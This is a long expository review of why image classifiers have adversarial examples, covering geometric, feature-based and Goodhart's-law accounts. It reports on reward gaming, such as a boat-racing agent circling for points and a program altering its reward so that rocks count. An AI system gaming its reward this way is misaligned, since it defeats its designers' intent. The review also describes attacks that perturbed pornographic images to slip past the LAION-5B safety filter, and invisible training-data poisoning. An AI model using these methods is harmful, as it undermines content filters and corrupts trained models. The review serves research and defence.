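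Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those that better resisted small changes had fewer such dimensions, though even the best had about 250. Salvatore and colleagues take this as evidence for a common cause, reasoning that a class region that fills almost all of input space must pass close to every image. The correlation may be partly built into the method. Each search starts from noise that varies in every pixel and stops at the first success, so if a tiny change is enough to succeed on a network, the images the search finds will still vary in nearly every dimension.

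### A boundary tilted along unused directions

Tanay and Griffin rejected the linear explanation in 2016. Their first objection was that although the change in the score grows with the number of inputs, so does the score itself, if the extra inputs resemble the old ones. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51, and trained a linear support vector machine on each version. Both had an error rate of 2.7 percent, and making either one misclassify 99 percent of the test images took a change of about 0.16 per pixel.

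They also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. To cross its boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, which a person would also see as halfway between the classes. So a linear score with 10,000 inputs is not enough to cause adversarial examples.

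They proposed instead that the learned boundary separates the data well but lies close to the data, because it tilts along directions in which the data barely vary. Rule B, the badly tilted line in the plane, had just one unused input, with a large weight. With thousands of unused inputs, both the weights and the changes to the inputs can be inconspicuous.

Suppose that the class depends on the sign of one informative input, which is 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. Another 3,000 inputs are always zero in training. The classifier gives the informative input a weight of 1 and each unused input a weight of 0.2. It classifies every example correctly, and a positive example scores exactly 1, as it would if the unused weights were zero. The length of the weight vector is

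√(1² + 3,000 × 0.2²) = √121 = 11,

so the learned boundary is only 1/11, or about 0.09, from the example. The true boundary is at distance 1. To reach the learned boundary by the shortest route, the attacker subtracts 1/121 of each weight from the corresponding input. The informative input falls by 0.008 and each unused input by 0.00165. The unused inputs account for more than 99 percent of the fall in the score.

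Random noise rarely moves an input far in this direction. Noise of length 1/11 is spread over 3,001 dimensions, so its component toward the boundary is typically about 55 times too short. The noise would have to be 55 times as large, with a length of about 5, to push an input across the boundary even one time in six. An engineer who tested this classifier with moderate noise would conclude that it was very stable.

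In this example, 3,000 small changes add up, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' arithmetic, but Tanay and Griffin's objection does not apply because the unused inputs add nothing to the score of real data. With the same weights, 75 unused inputs would put the boundary at distance 1/2, and 150,000 would put it at about 1/77. Later proofs link the number of unused dimensions to vulnerability more generally.

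### What regularisation did

Whether training produces such weights depends partly on regularisation, a penalty on large weights that discourages a classifier from fitting every oddity of its training examples. Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines on the 3s and 7s with seven levels of regularisation. They compared each boundary with that of the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns an image to whichever class average is closer. The two boundaries were 4 degrees apart with the strongest regularisation and 83 degrees apart with the weakest.

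*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) relates this angle to robustness. The distance from a class average to the boundary, taken as the mean over the two classes, is half the distance between the class averages multiplied by the cosine of the angle. At 83 degrees the cosine is about 1/8, so the boundary is about an eighth as far from the class averages as it would be without tilt. In the example with 3,000 unused inputs, the angle is about 85 degrees and the cosine is about 1/11.

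Some tilting is useful, since test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation, where the classifier used each direction roughly in proportion to how much the data varied along it. With less regularisation, training error approached zero but test error rose. The weights also shifted towards directions in which the data varied little, and they began to look like random noise. Tanay and Griffin concluded that the strongest adversarial examples came from overfitting and that proper regularisation could prevent them.

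The experiment complicates that conclusion. The support vector machines never tilted along directions in which the data did not vary, because there was nothing in those directions to overfit. The 3,000 inputs that are always zero are therefore an idealisation, and nonzero weights on such inputs would have to come from something other than overfitting, such as the random weights from which gradient descent starts.

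The other complication is preprocessing. Engineers often rescale inputs so that each varies by the same amount, which magnifies the faintest variations most. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled each pixel this way and chose the regularisation that gave the best accuracy, test error was only 1.2 percent, but the boundary was about 85 degrees from that of the nearest-centroid classifier. An attacker could change the answer by altering pixels at the edge of the image without touching the digit. A second method, which rescales combinations of pixels, magnified rounding errors. Its test error was 1.5 percent, and a change of around 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it. A penalty on the weights thus helped only when it applied to the original pixels. A deep network computes many layers of new features from those pixels, and Tanay and Griffin did not know how to regularise one effectively. They hypothesised that boundaries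 also tilt in deep networks.

### What each explanation predicts

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, added random noise to adversarial images to test whether they lie in isolated pockets, which a little noise should push them out of. They used 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers and tested every image 100 times at each noise level. Pushing all the images out of the adversarial regions took noise considerably stronger than the change that had created them, especially for the ImageNet network, so the regions are not tiny. The original images still withstood much more noise than the adversarial ones.

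In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the regions more directly. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they found the direction in which the boundary was closest, then the closest direction at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, and was usually similar in random directions between these 50. They concluded that adversarial examples are not isolated, at least within these 50 of the 3,072 possible directions.

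The pocket picture may still be partly correct, because a region that is wide in 50 directions can be narrow in many of the other 150,000. *Multi-attacks* (2023) describes a single small change that, when added to each of more than 100 photographs, makes a network assign every one to a different, arbitrarily chosen class. From this, the paper roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁰⁰ or more separate class regions around every image.

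The linear account predicts that adversarial examples should occur along a line, not just in a small region. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a 4 steadily along the attack direction and found that the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. The account also predicts that classifiers which respond less linearly should be harder to fool. The RBF network only partly fits this prediction. The one-step attack gave it an error rate of 55.4 percent, but its average confidence in those errors was just 1.2 percent. The account does less well at explaining why two linear classifiers with the same number of inputs can differ greatly in robustness. Tanay and Griffin trained such a pair, one with regularisation and one without, after replacing 5 percent of their half-black and half-white images with pure noise. The regularised classifier's boundary was 3 degrees from that of the nearest-centroid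 classifier, and the unregularised one's was 87 degrees from it. The attack on the unregularised classifier was barely visible.

Only the tilting account predicts that adversarial changes should concentrate in directions along which the data vary little. Researchers can check this with principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the data vary along them. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) found that adversarial images have abnormally large variation along the low-ranked components, which reliably distinguishes them from clean images on MNIST and two other datasets. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) found more mixed results. The top components account for little of the change, and the middle ones contribute most individually. The lowest contribute very little each but a large share together, because there are so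 many.

The pattern at the bottom of the ranking resembles the 3,000 unused inputs, each of which moves by less than 0.002. The prominence of the middle components fits less well with the simplest version of tilting, though it is similar to what happened in Tanay and Griffin's own support vector machines, which tilted only where the data varied at least a little. Neither result shows that overfitting causes the tilt in a deep network, and Paiton and colleagues leave the link between boundary shape and overfitting as a question for future work.

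Researchers are still proposing other explanations. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) see no consensus on the basic mechanism and propose that the cause may be superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. In small artificial models, they found that changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they showed only that training for robustness affects superposition, so it remains unclear whether superposition makes such a network fragile.

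## Unavoidable geometry or fragile features, 2018 to 2019

The explanations proposed up to 2016 mostly attributed adversarial examples to a flaw in the classifier, either too much linearity or a boundary tilted along directions in which the data hardly vary. In 2018 several groups argued that the cause was high-dimensional space, where almost any boundary passes close to almost every point. A year later another group attributed the problem to the training images, which contain faint patterns that predict the label correctly but that a small change can reverse. The two accounts differ on whether a better classifier could avoid adversarial examples, and on what it would have to sacrifice to do so.

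### Errors too rare to sample

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, chose a task for which they knew the true boundary. Each input is a point on one of two spheres in 500-dimensional space, both centered at the origin, with radius 1 for one class and 1.3 for the other. To separate the classes without error, a classifier only has to check whether a point's distance from the origin exceeds, say, 1.15. With that threshold, an attacker has to move a point by at least 0.15 to change the classifier's answer.

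Gilmer and colleagues trained a neural network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They searched for errors by moving points in small steps that raised the network's loss. After each step they returned the point to its sphere, which kept its true class unchanged and kept it in the region where the data lie. They found errors close to typical points. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, they found no errors this way.

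A simpler network shows how errors can be so close and yet so rare. Its score is

α1·z1² + α2·z2² + … + α500·z500²,

where the z's are the point's coordinates after a rotation, and it answers "outer" if the score is above 1. The network is perfect only if every α lies between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1. But on a typical inner point each squared coordinate is small, around 1/500, so the score is close to the average of the α's. If that average is 0.8, a typical inner point scores about 0.8 and a typical outer point about 1.35. Both answers are right even if many of the α's are outside the permitted range. An error requires a point that leans heavily towards directions with a wrong α. If α1 is 1.2, for example, the point (1, 0, …, 0) scores 1.2 and the network places it on the wrong sphere. Random sampling practically never produces such a point. After training on a million examples, most of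 the α's were out of range, although the estimated error rate was no more than about one in 100 billion. With unlimited data, all 500 were correct.

Gilmer and colleagues also started this network with every α in range, then trained it. The average loss on test data fell, but the worst loss rose, and after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again. The average loss is only a proxy for making no errors, and lowering it here created errors.

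They also proved a limit that applies to any classifier on this task. If it misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error can be at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1 percent allows an average distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in 10 million allows 0.23. Doubling that to 0.46 would require an error rate of around 10⁻²⁵. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three different designs, and as long as the error rate was high enough to measure, the distances were close to this limit. Changing the design therefore made little difference, and the only effective defence on this task is to make fewer errors.

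The limit does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, such as the rule that compares a point's distance from the centre with 1.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another robust solution, which doesn't require knowing where the centre is. In 500 dimensions, two random inner points are nearly always about 1.41 apart, two outer points about 1.84, and one of each about 1.64. Linking all pairs whose distance is below a threshold slightly above 1.41 therefore joins the inner points into a dense cluster and leaves the outer points isolated. Giving each point the class of its nearest neighbour fails because outer points are closer to inner points than to each other.

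Real images also leave more room for improvement than the spheres do. For the MNIST digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1 percent of the images but was 6.59 away from an image on average. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 percent, the average distance from an image to an error was only 1.3. This limit would therefore allow a digit classifier to be about five times as robust without making fewer errors.

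### Concentration of measure

The limit for the spheres follows from concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all the volume lies close to any set that contains half of it. On a globe of radius 1, the northern hemisphere and a strip 0.1 wide to the south of it cover 55 percent of the surface. On a sphere of the same radius in 500 dimensions, the same regions cover at least 94.8 percent, and widening the strip to 0.2 raises this to at least 99.997 percent. This happens because the squares of the 500 coordinates must add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 0.045, and nearly every point is close to the equator, whichever way it is drawn.

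Of all sets that cover half the sphere, the hemisphere has the shortest border, much as a circle has the shortest perimeter for its area. A strip of the same width around any other such set therefore adds at least as much area. Mathematicians call such results isoperimetric inequalities. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains the version for normally distributed data, where a strip adds the least when the set's boundary is flat.

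Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, applied this to images. Suppose that a classifier assigns some class to no more than half of all possible images. The other classes then fill at least half the space, so almost every possible image is a short step from one of them. For images with n pixel values between 0 and 1, take a random image from the class. The chance that the classifier already gets it wrong, or that an attacker can change the answer within an L2 distance of ε, is at least

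1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

Here U is the class's greatest density relative to an even spread over all possible images. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrected a misprint in the exponent of the published theorem. If U is 1, the formula gives 99.3 percent for ε = 1, however many pixels the image has. In a colour photograph with 150,528 values, a distance of 1 is an average change of 0.0026 per value, or less than one brightness step.

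The result is useful only if U is not too large. Suppose each pixel value in images of some class stays within half of its possible range. The class then occupies at most a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the space, so U is at least 2ⁿ. In that case, the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches an average change of about 0.47 per value, and changing every pixel by nearly half the brightness range can obviously fool a classifier.

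U is also likely to be large for photographs. The theorem applies to any way of dividing images into classes, including a careful human's. If U were small, the human's boundary would also run close to nearly every photograph, and invisible changes would alter people's answers too. They don't, so photographs must be packed tightly enough to make U large.

Shafahi and colleagues knew that neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, which raises U. To test whether extra pixels alone make images easier to attack, they enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones. They proved that this does not alter the fundamental limit on the change per pixel. Ordinary networks nevertheless became much easier to fool on the larger images. Networks that had undergone adversarial training, which uses images altered at each step to raise the network's error, followed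 the predicted scaling. Shafahi and colleagues therefore attributed the difference to weak training.

Shafahi and colleagues compared images of digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 values. The photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They concluded that the complexity of the images mattered more than their size, and that the question in their title, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", was ill-posed. Every classification problem has some limit on robustness, but the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the distance measure, and nobody can calculate it for real photographs.

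### Testing the theorem on real images

Enlarging a digit by copying its pixels adds no detail, so it doesn't show what happens when real images gain resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues started with large images and shrank them. They used 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes, and 17,411 AI-generated pictures that the classifier had to attribute to one of ten image generators.

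They first measured how much of the space each class occupies by computing the smallest box, with sides along the principal components, that contained all its examples. For the seeds, the geometric mean of the sides, calculated from the boxes' volumes, was about 45 percent of the full brightness range at 32 by 32 pixels and about 5 percent at 96 by 96. The boxes for the other two collections also shrank. Because the number of sides also grows, the volume falls at least exponentially with the number of dimensions, and U rises accordingly. Even for the seeds at the lowest resolution, the theorem guarantees nothing for changes smaller than about half the brightness range per value, while successful attacks typically needed a hundredth of that range or less.

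The exact volumes are less certain. The calculation requires more images than dimensions, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made at least 30,000 per class by rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. They presented the extra images as a numerical device, not as a faithful sample of the class. A class with 300 original seed photographs may well look more tightly packed than all possible photographs of that seed would.

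If the classes are so tightly packed, higher resolution might make classifiers safer. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this by training 192 networks, combining four architectures, four resolutions and the three collections with no defence, JPEG compression, noise removal or adversarial training. The table shows how large a change it took to fool the most robust network at each resolution on 90 percent of the images it had classified correctly. The figures are converted from the published mean squared changes.

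| Images | Change per value, in brightness steps: 64 × 64 | Change per value, in brightness steps: 400 × 400 | Total L2 change: 64 × 64 | Total L2 change: 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated pictures | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Attacks became easier in the sense that each pixel had to change less. The mean squared change fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the AI-generated pictures. The change per pixel is a better guide than the total to what a viewer would notice. The total L2 change rose, however, by a factor of 2.7 at most, so an attacker with a fixed L2 budget would not have benefited. The total would have risen by a factor of 6.25 if extra resolution had not affected the change per pixel, as in the theorem about enlarged digits.

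Making the network give a particular wrong answer required a larger change to the image than making it give any wrong answer. For the seeds, the mean squared change was 3.8 times as large at the lowest resolution and 2.25 times as large at the highest. For the AI-generated pictures, the ratio was slightly higher at the highest resolution than at the lowest. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that the extra change needed vanishes as dimensions increase, but their proof assumes the same bounded density that their measurements contradict.

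These results leave the cause open. The theorem's premise fails, so the theorem can't explain the attacks, but that doesn't show that robust classifiers exist. In 2023 Pal and colleagues proved that tight packing is necessary for a robust classifier. To guarantee one, the classes must also be far enough apart, which generally can't be checked for real photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues could not say whether geometry, the structure of real data or the design of neural networks was mainly responsible.

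*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional networks, the usual type for images, have adversarial examples even when their weights are random. The proof still relies on high-dimensional geometry, but it uses an isoperimetric inequality for the set of rotations. A random network has learned nothing, so its adversarial examples can't come from training data, which points to the network as their source. It is unclear how far the same mechanism operates in trained networks.

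### Useful but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that networks are fragile because they have learned real patterns in their data. They define a feature as any number computed from an input, such as a score for how furry an animal looks. The label y is 1 or −1, and the feature f is scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero when an attacker changes every input, within the budget, to make y·f(x) as small as possible. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test.

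For example, suppose an input x1 averages 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 1. Another input, x2, averages only 0.1 and −0.1, but with a standard deviation of 0.05. Both are normally distributed and independent within each class. An attacker who can change the inputs by an L2 distance of 0.2 can turn x2's average of 0.1 into −0.1, so x2 is non-robust, while x1 is robust. But x2 separates the classes more cleanly, so the most accurate classifier relies on it heavily, with a score of x1 + 40·x2. This classifier is right 98.7 percent of the time, compared with 84.1 percent for one that uses only x1. Under attack, its accuracy falls to 9 percent, while the x1-only classifier's falls to 79 percent.

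Rule B, the tilted line in the plane, also put a large weight on x2, but its training data did not support that weight. The weight of 40, by contrast, is correct for the data it was learned from, and more data of the same kind would confirm it.

### The relabelling experiment

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images in which only fragile features matched the label. They first trained a ResNet-50 image network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. For each training image, they chose a target class and altered the image, by at most 0.5 in L2, so that the network would assign it to that class. The change averages about two brightness steps per value, so the altered image looks almost exactly like the original. They then relabeled each altered image as its target class, trained a new network from scratch on these images, and tested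 it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

In one version of the experiment, they chose the target class at random. In the other, the target was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer", every deer "dog" and every dog "frog". They repeated both versions on photographs of animals from ImageNet, grouped into nine classes.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, ImageNet animals |
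|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class labelled as the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10 percent on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most surprising, because a network that learned only what people can see in those images would call cats "deer" and get nearly every test photograph wrong. The network scored 43.7 percent, so it must have learned from the faint alterations. The alterations that pushed cats towards "deer" contained patterns that also occur in photographs of deer, so the new network could recognise many deer even though every deer in its training set was labelled "dog".

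Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with a first network that had undergone adversarial training and so relied less on fragile features. This time the new network scored only 5.8 percent. When they shifted the test labels the same way as the training labels, it scored 65.5 percent, which means it had learned the visible content under the wrong names. The network from the original procedure scored 16.2 percent on the shifted labels.

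Before this, most researchers had regarded adversarial examples as aberrations that better training or more data should remove. If the alterations had only exploited one network's mistakes, a second network could not have learned from them how to classify new photographs. NeurIPS (2019), which published the paper, reported that all the reviewers had agreed at an early stage on its merits and originality.

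The result could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If fragile features are in the data, separately trained networks are likely to learn many of the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues checked this by training five architectures on the relabelled images. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from those images.

In a companion experiment, they tried to remove the fragile features from the data. For each CIFAR-10 image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until the two had nearly the same representation in the next-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network. They then gave the adjusted image the original's label. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with 85.4 percent accuracy and, for an L2 budget of 0.25, 48.2 percent robust accuracy. The same training on the original images gave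 95.3 percent and 4.5 percent. Changing only the data made the network much more robust, though still well short of the 82.5 percent robust accuracy that adversarial training achieved.

Ilyas and colleagues also argued that geometry does not fully explain fragility. Geometry may impose limits, but people can train reasonably robust classifiers on the same images. With a budget of 0.5, their adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 70.9 percent, compared with zero for the ordinary network, so fragility was avoidable for most CIFAR-10 images, at least at that budget.

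### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several replies to Ilyas and colleagues, along with their responses. In one reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) looked for changes that fooled one network but not ten others trained separately on the same data. These changes fooled the target network 98.6 percent of the time, but a newly trained network gave the same wrong answer only 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for standard adversarial examples.

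Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, with each class relabelled as the next. A network trained on standard adversarial examples scored 23.7 percent on correctly labelled photographs. A network trained on the new kind scored 2.5 percent, and 75.9 percent on shifted labels, so it had learned the visible content and nothing useful from the alterations. Adversarial examples without useful features therefore exist in large numbers, but the standard search tends to find examples that contain them.

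A network can be fragile even when its training data contains no fragile features. Nakkiran generated images that were entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and gave a tenth of them the wrong label. On a scale from −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier still classifies such images correctly when every pixel changes by up to 0.9. A network trained on 10,000 of them until it fitted 99.9 percent of the labels, including the wrong ones, misclassified almost every test image after a change of 0.01. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust. Overfitting caused the fragility in this case, consistent with what Tanay and Griffin had argued in 2016.

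Nakkiran also objected to the definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, one can construct a fragile one with the same values on all the data. The scores of rules A and B, x1 and x1 + 10·x2, are such a pair. By this definition, every dataset has non-robust features, even the data for those rules, where the fragility comes entirely from x2, an input that carries no information. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that their definition was too loose in a similar way, but pointed out that their experiment didn't depend on it, because altering an input that carries no information would not have taught the second network to recognise deer.

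Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, questioned the version with random labels. An alteration towards "deer" may also very slightly strengthen visible, robust signs of a deer, and a new network could learn from those. A linear classifier that used only robust features reached 23.5 percent accuracy after training on the randomly labelled images, so robust features probably account for some of the 63.3 percent. After training on the images labelled with the next class, it reached 6.81 percent, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7 percent is therefore stronger evidence than the 63.3 percent, although it is lower.

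Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the alterations were unnecessary. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1 percent accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training images that it got wrong. He left these images unaltered and labelled them with the network's wrong answers. A new network trained on them scored 49.7 percent on correctly labelled photographs. In Wallace's view, the wrong labels leak information about the network that produced them, so the second network partly copies the first. He also trained a network on pictures of clothing that a digit classifier had labelled as digits, and it classified 91 percent of MNIST digits correctly.

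Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that copying of this kind was what they had proposed. If a half-trained network labels a horse on grass a "frog" because of the green background, the next network learns from that label that green suggests frogs, which is often true. They added that the labels on Nakkiran's images also agreed with the first network's answers, yet the second network learned nothing useful from them. This is a good answer to Wallace, because agreement with the first network's answers was evidently not enough. The images also had to contain patterns that work on new photographs.

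Engstrom and colleagues replied to Nakkiran that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do. They argued that removing a network's bugs would therefore not be enough to make it robust. This claim is weaker than the original paper's title, but the experiments support it.

Later papers keep both kinds but disagree about how much the useful ones matter. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that Ilyas and colleagues measured usefulness only for classifiers trained on labelled images, and it counts a feature as truly useful only if it also works under other training methods. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one set of weights.

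### What each account implies for remedies

If the geometric account is right, a defence has to reduce errors on ordinary data, and judging by the spheres, small gains in robustness would require enormous reductions. Where the limit comes from the data, no training method can overcome it. Shafahi and colleagues suggested some ways round it. A classifier could answer "don't know" over most of the space, although an attacker could still push good images into that region. Engineers could describe images with fewer numbers, such as by compressing them, provided that this doesn't reduce accuracy or pack the classes more densely. Harmful changes might also be too hard for an attacker to find, even if they exist.

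Bugs like those Nakkiran describes need more familiar fixes, such as more data, cleaner labels and stopping training before the network fits every quirk in the training data. Stopping early was enough to fix the problem for the black and white images.

None of these repairs removes a useful but fragile feature, because the feature improves accuracy on new photographs of the same kind. Labels alone don't show which of several predictive patterns people would accept as a reason for the answer. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that engineers have to build that preference into training, and adversarial training is one way to do so. It usually lowers accuracy, because the network must stop using some information that predicts the label. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 95.3 to 90.8 percent. This loss isn't inevitable, since they also constructed a dataset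 on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, though ordinary training produces a fragile one.

Fragile features also let attackers interfere with training. Nakkiran pointed out that the relabelling experiment works in reverse. Someone who can invisibly alter every training image, while leaving the labels correct, can make the trained network systematically confuse classes. From the published CIFAR-10 result, he calculated that the network would give the attacker's chosen wrong answer for 43.7 percent of ordinary photographs. Checking the labels would not reveal the tampering.

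## Whether Goodhart's law covers classifier failures, 2017 to 2025

Training a classifier raises a measurable score that agrees with people's judgement on the test data, but someone then finds inputs on which the two disagree. Since about 2017, researchers have argued over whether the resemblance to Goodhart's law explains anything about these failures. The question is difficult partly because the law's classic wording, that a regularity collapses under pressure, doesn't specify how it collapses.

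Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four mechanisms, which Garrabrant had proposed earlier. In their model, a regulator wants to select states of the world by a goal G but can't observe G, so it accepts every state whose proxy M is at least some threshold c. A classifier that accepts every input scoring above a threshold does the same thing.

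### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus random error, M = G + noise, so selecting for high M also selects for high error. Suppose a lender's classifier scores applicants this way, with creditworthiness and noise each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the lender accepts everyone who scores at least 2, the accepted applicants score 2.64 on average, but their creditworthiness averages only 1.32. With a threshold of 4, the averages are 4.42 and 2.21. The overestimate grows, but the accepted applicants also get better, so the lender should still prefer high scores. Halving every score would remove the overestimate. Selecting on an imperfect score produces this effect even if nobody tries to raise the score.

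Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches inputs where the observed relationship no longer holds. Sometimes the true relationship was always more complicated than the learned rule, but the difference was too small to notice in the data. For example, if the goal is G = x − 0.1x² and every training example has x between 0 and 1, the simpler rule M = x is off by at most 0.1 on those examples. But M keeps rising as x increases, while G peaks at 2.5 when x is 5, returns to 0 when x is 10 and falls to −20 when x is 20, so choosing the input with the highest M can give a very bad result. In other cases the relationship itself changes beyond some point, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit.

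For classifiers, the obvious extremal case of Goodhart's law is the images resembling television static that digit networks labelled as digits with near certainty. Researchers found these images by searching for high scores. Such a failure requires a search or a very large pool of candidates, but not an opponent, because the searcher may sincerely want a picture of a digit.

Unlike the first two mechanisms, which only require someone to choose among inputs, causal Goodhart requires someone to change them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a hypothetical model trained to judge answers. If informative answers tend to be long, the model may learn to reward length. The longest answers in an existing set will still tend to be informative, but padding an answer makes it longer without adding information. The person who pads it may mean well. For example, a company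 might ask its staff for longer answers because it believes that length helps readers.

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with a different goal. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the regulator's metric is its goal plus some other quantity X, and an outsider arranges for high values of X to coincide with what the outsider wants. When the regulator selects high scores, it also selects for the outsider's goal. Job applicants who inflate a number to pass a screening rule fall into this category, as do spammers.

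The makers of LAION-5B, a very large public collection of captioned images, used a filter to help remove unsafe pictures. It flagged 176 million images, about 3 percent of the collection. The filter is a small classifier on top of CLIP, the model that matches images with captions. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) changed each pixel value in pornographic images by at most 8 brightness steps, so that CLIP represented them much like a set of 16 harmless pictures. The filter caught 99.6 percent of the originals but only 28.2 percent of the altered images, even though the attack did not use the small classifier. An attack that did use the classifier got every image past the filter.

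In Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial case, unlike the other three, an opponent makes the proxy fail. The opponent does this by exploiting noise, pushing inputs to extremes or manipulating causes, so the proxy still fails in one of the other three ways. The opponent mainly makes the failure faster and more frequent.

### A map of objectives

In 2019 the AI safety researchers Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar asked where these mechanisms enter between people's wishes and a system's behaviour. They started from an existing scheme with three objectives: the ideal one people have in mind, the one designers state, and the one the system's behaviour reveals. They added the best objective that the designers' chosen formalism can express and the objective as the code implements it, which makes five objectives with four gaps between them.

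| Gap | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Between people's wishes and the best objective the formalism can express | Regressional | A reward function too simple to describe what people want |
| Between that best objective and the stated one | Extremal | In a boat race, the program circles to hit the same reward markers and never finishes |
| Between the stated objective and the code | Causal | A program with the task of delivering diamonds alters its reward so that rocks count |
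| Between the code and the behaviour | None (a robustness problem) | Unsafe exploration |

By this table's classification, most brittle boundaries are unrelated to Goodhart's law. Rule B, the tilted line in the plane, belongs in the last row because its boundary was wrong even though the labels were correct and the training procedure worked as written.

Krakovna and Kumar were unsure where adversarial Goodhart fits. They thought it could occur anywhere in the first three rows, because an adversary can exploit any difference between the ideal objective and its implementation. Attacks on classifiers are harder to place because they typically exploit the fourth row. Krakovna and Kumar also doubted whether the line between regressional and extremal failures was in the right place, since a badly chosen formalism can produce systematic errors as well as noise.

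They suggest a way to resolve this in a remark about a different problem, in which a trained system pursues its own objective, learned during training. From the outside this is a robustness problem, but if one treats the learned objective as a proxy for the stated one, it can take any of the four Goodhart forms. The same holds for a classifier's score. Rule B's error at (0.98, −0.12) is a robustness failure to the engineer who trained it, but a flaw in the proxy to anyone who then uses the score as the stated objective when looking for good inputs.

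### Errors somewhere, or errors where people look

Sören Mind (2017), in *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"*, made a strong case for the analogy. If an AI uses a neural network to estimate a desirable feature of the world's state, and can alter that state to raise the estimate, the result is the standard problem of adversarial examples, because the state is the network's input. The main requirement is an input with many dimensions. Mind added that just picking the highest-scoring of many data points can count as a kind of evolutionary search.

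John Maxwell (2019), in *The Goodhart Game*, thought the analogy between adversarial attacks and Goodhart's law was only an aid to intuition. An attacker looks for an input that the classifier gets wrong, whereas under Goodhart's law the AI looks for an input that maximises something and may or may not land on an error. Maxwell thought the two had little in common except that the model does badly on parts of the input space, which just means that classifiers make errors.

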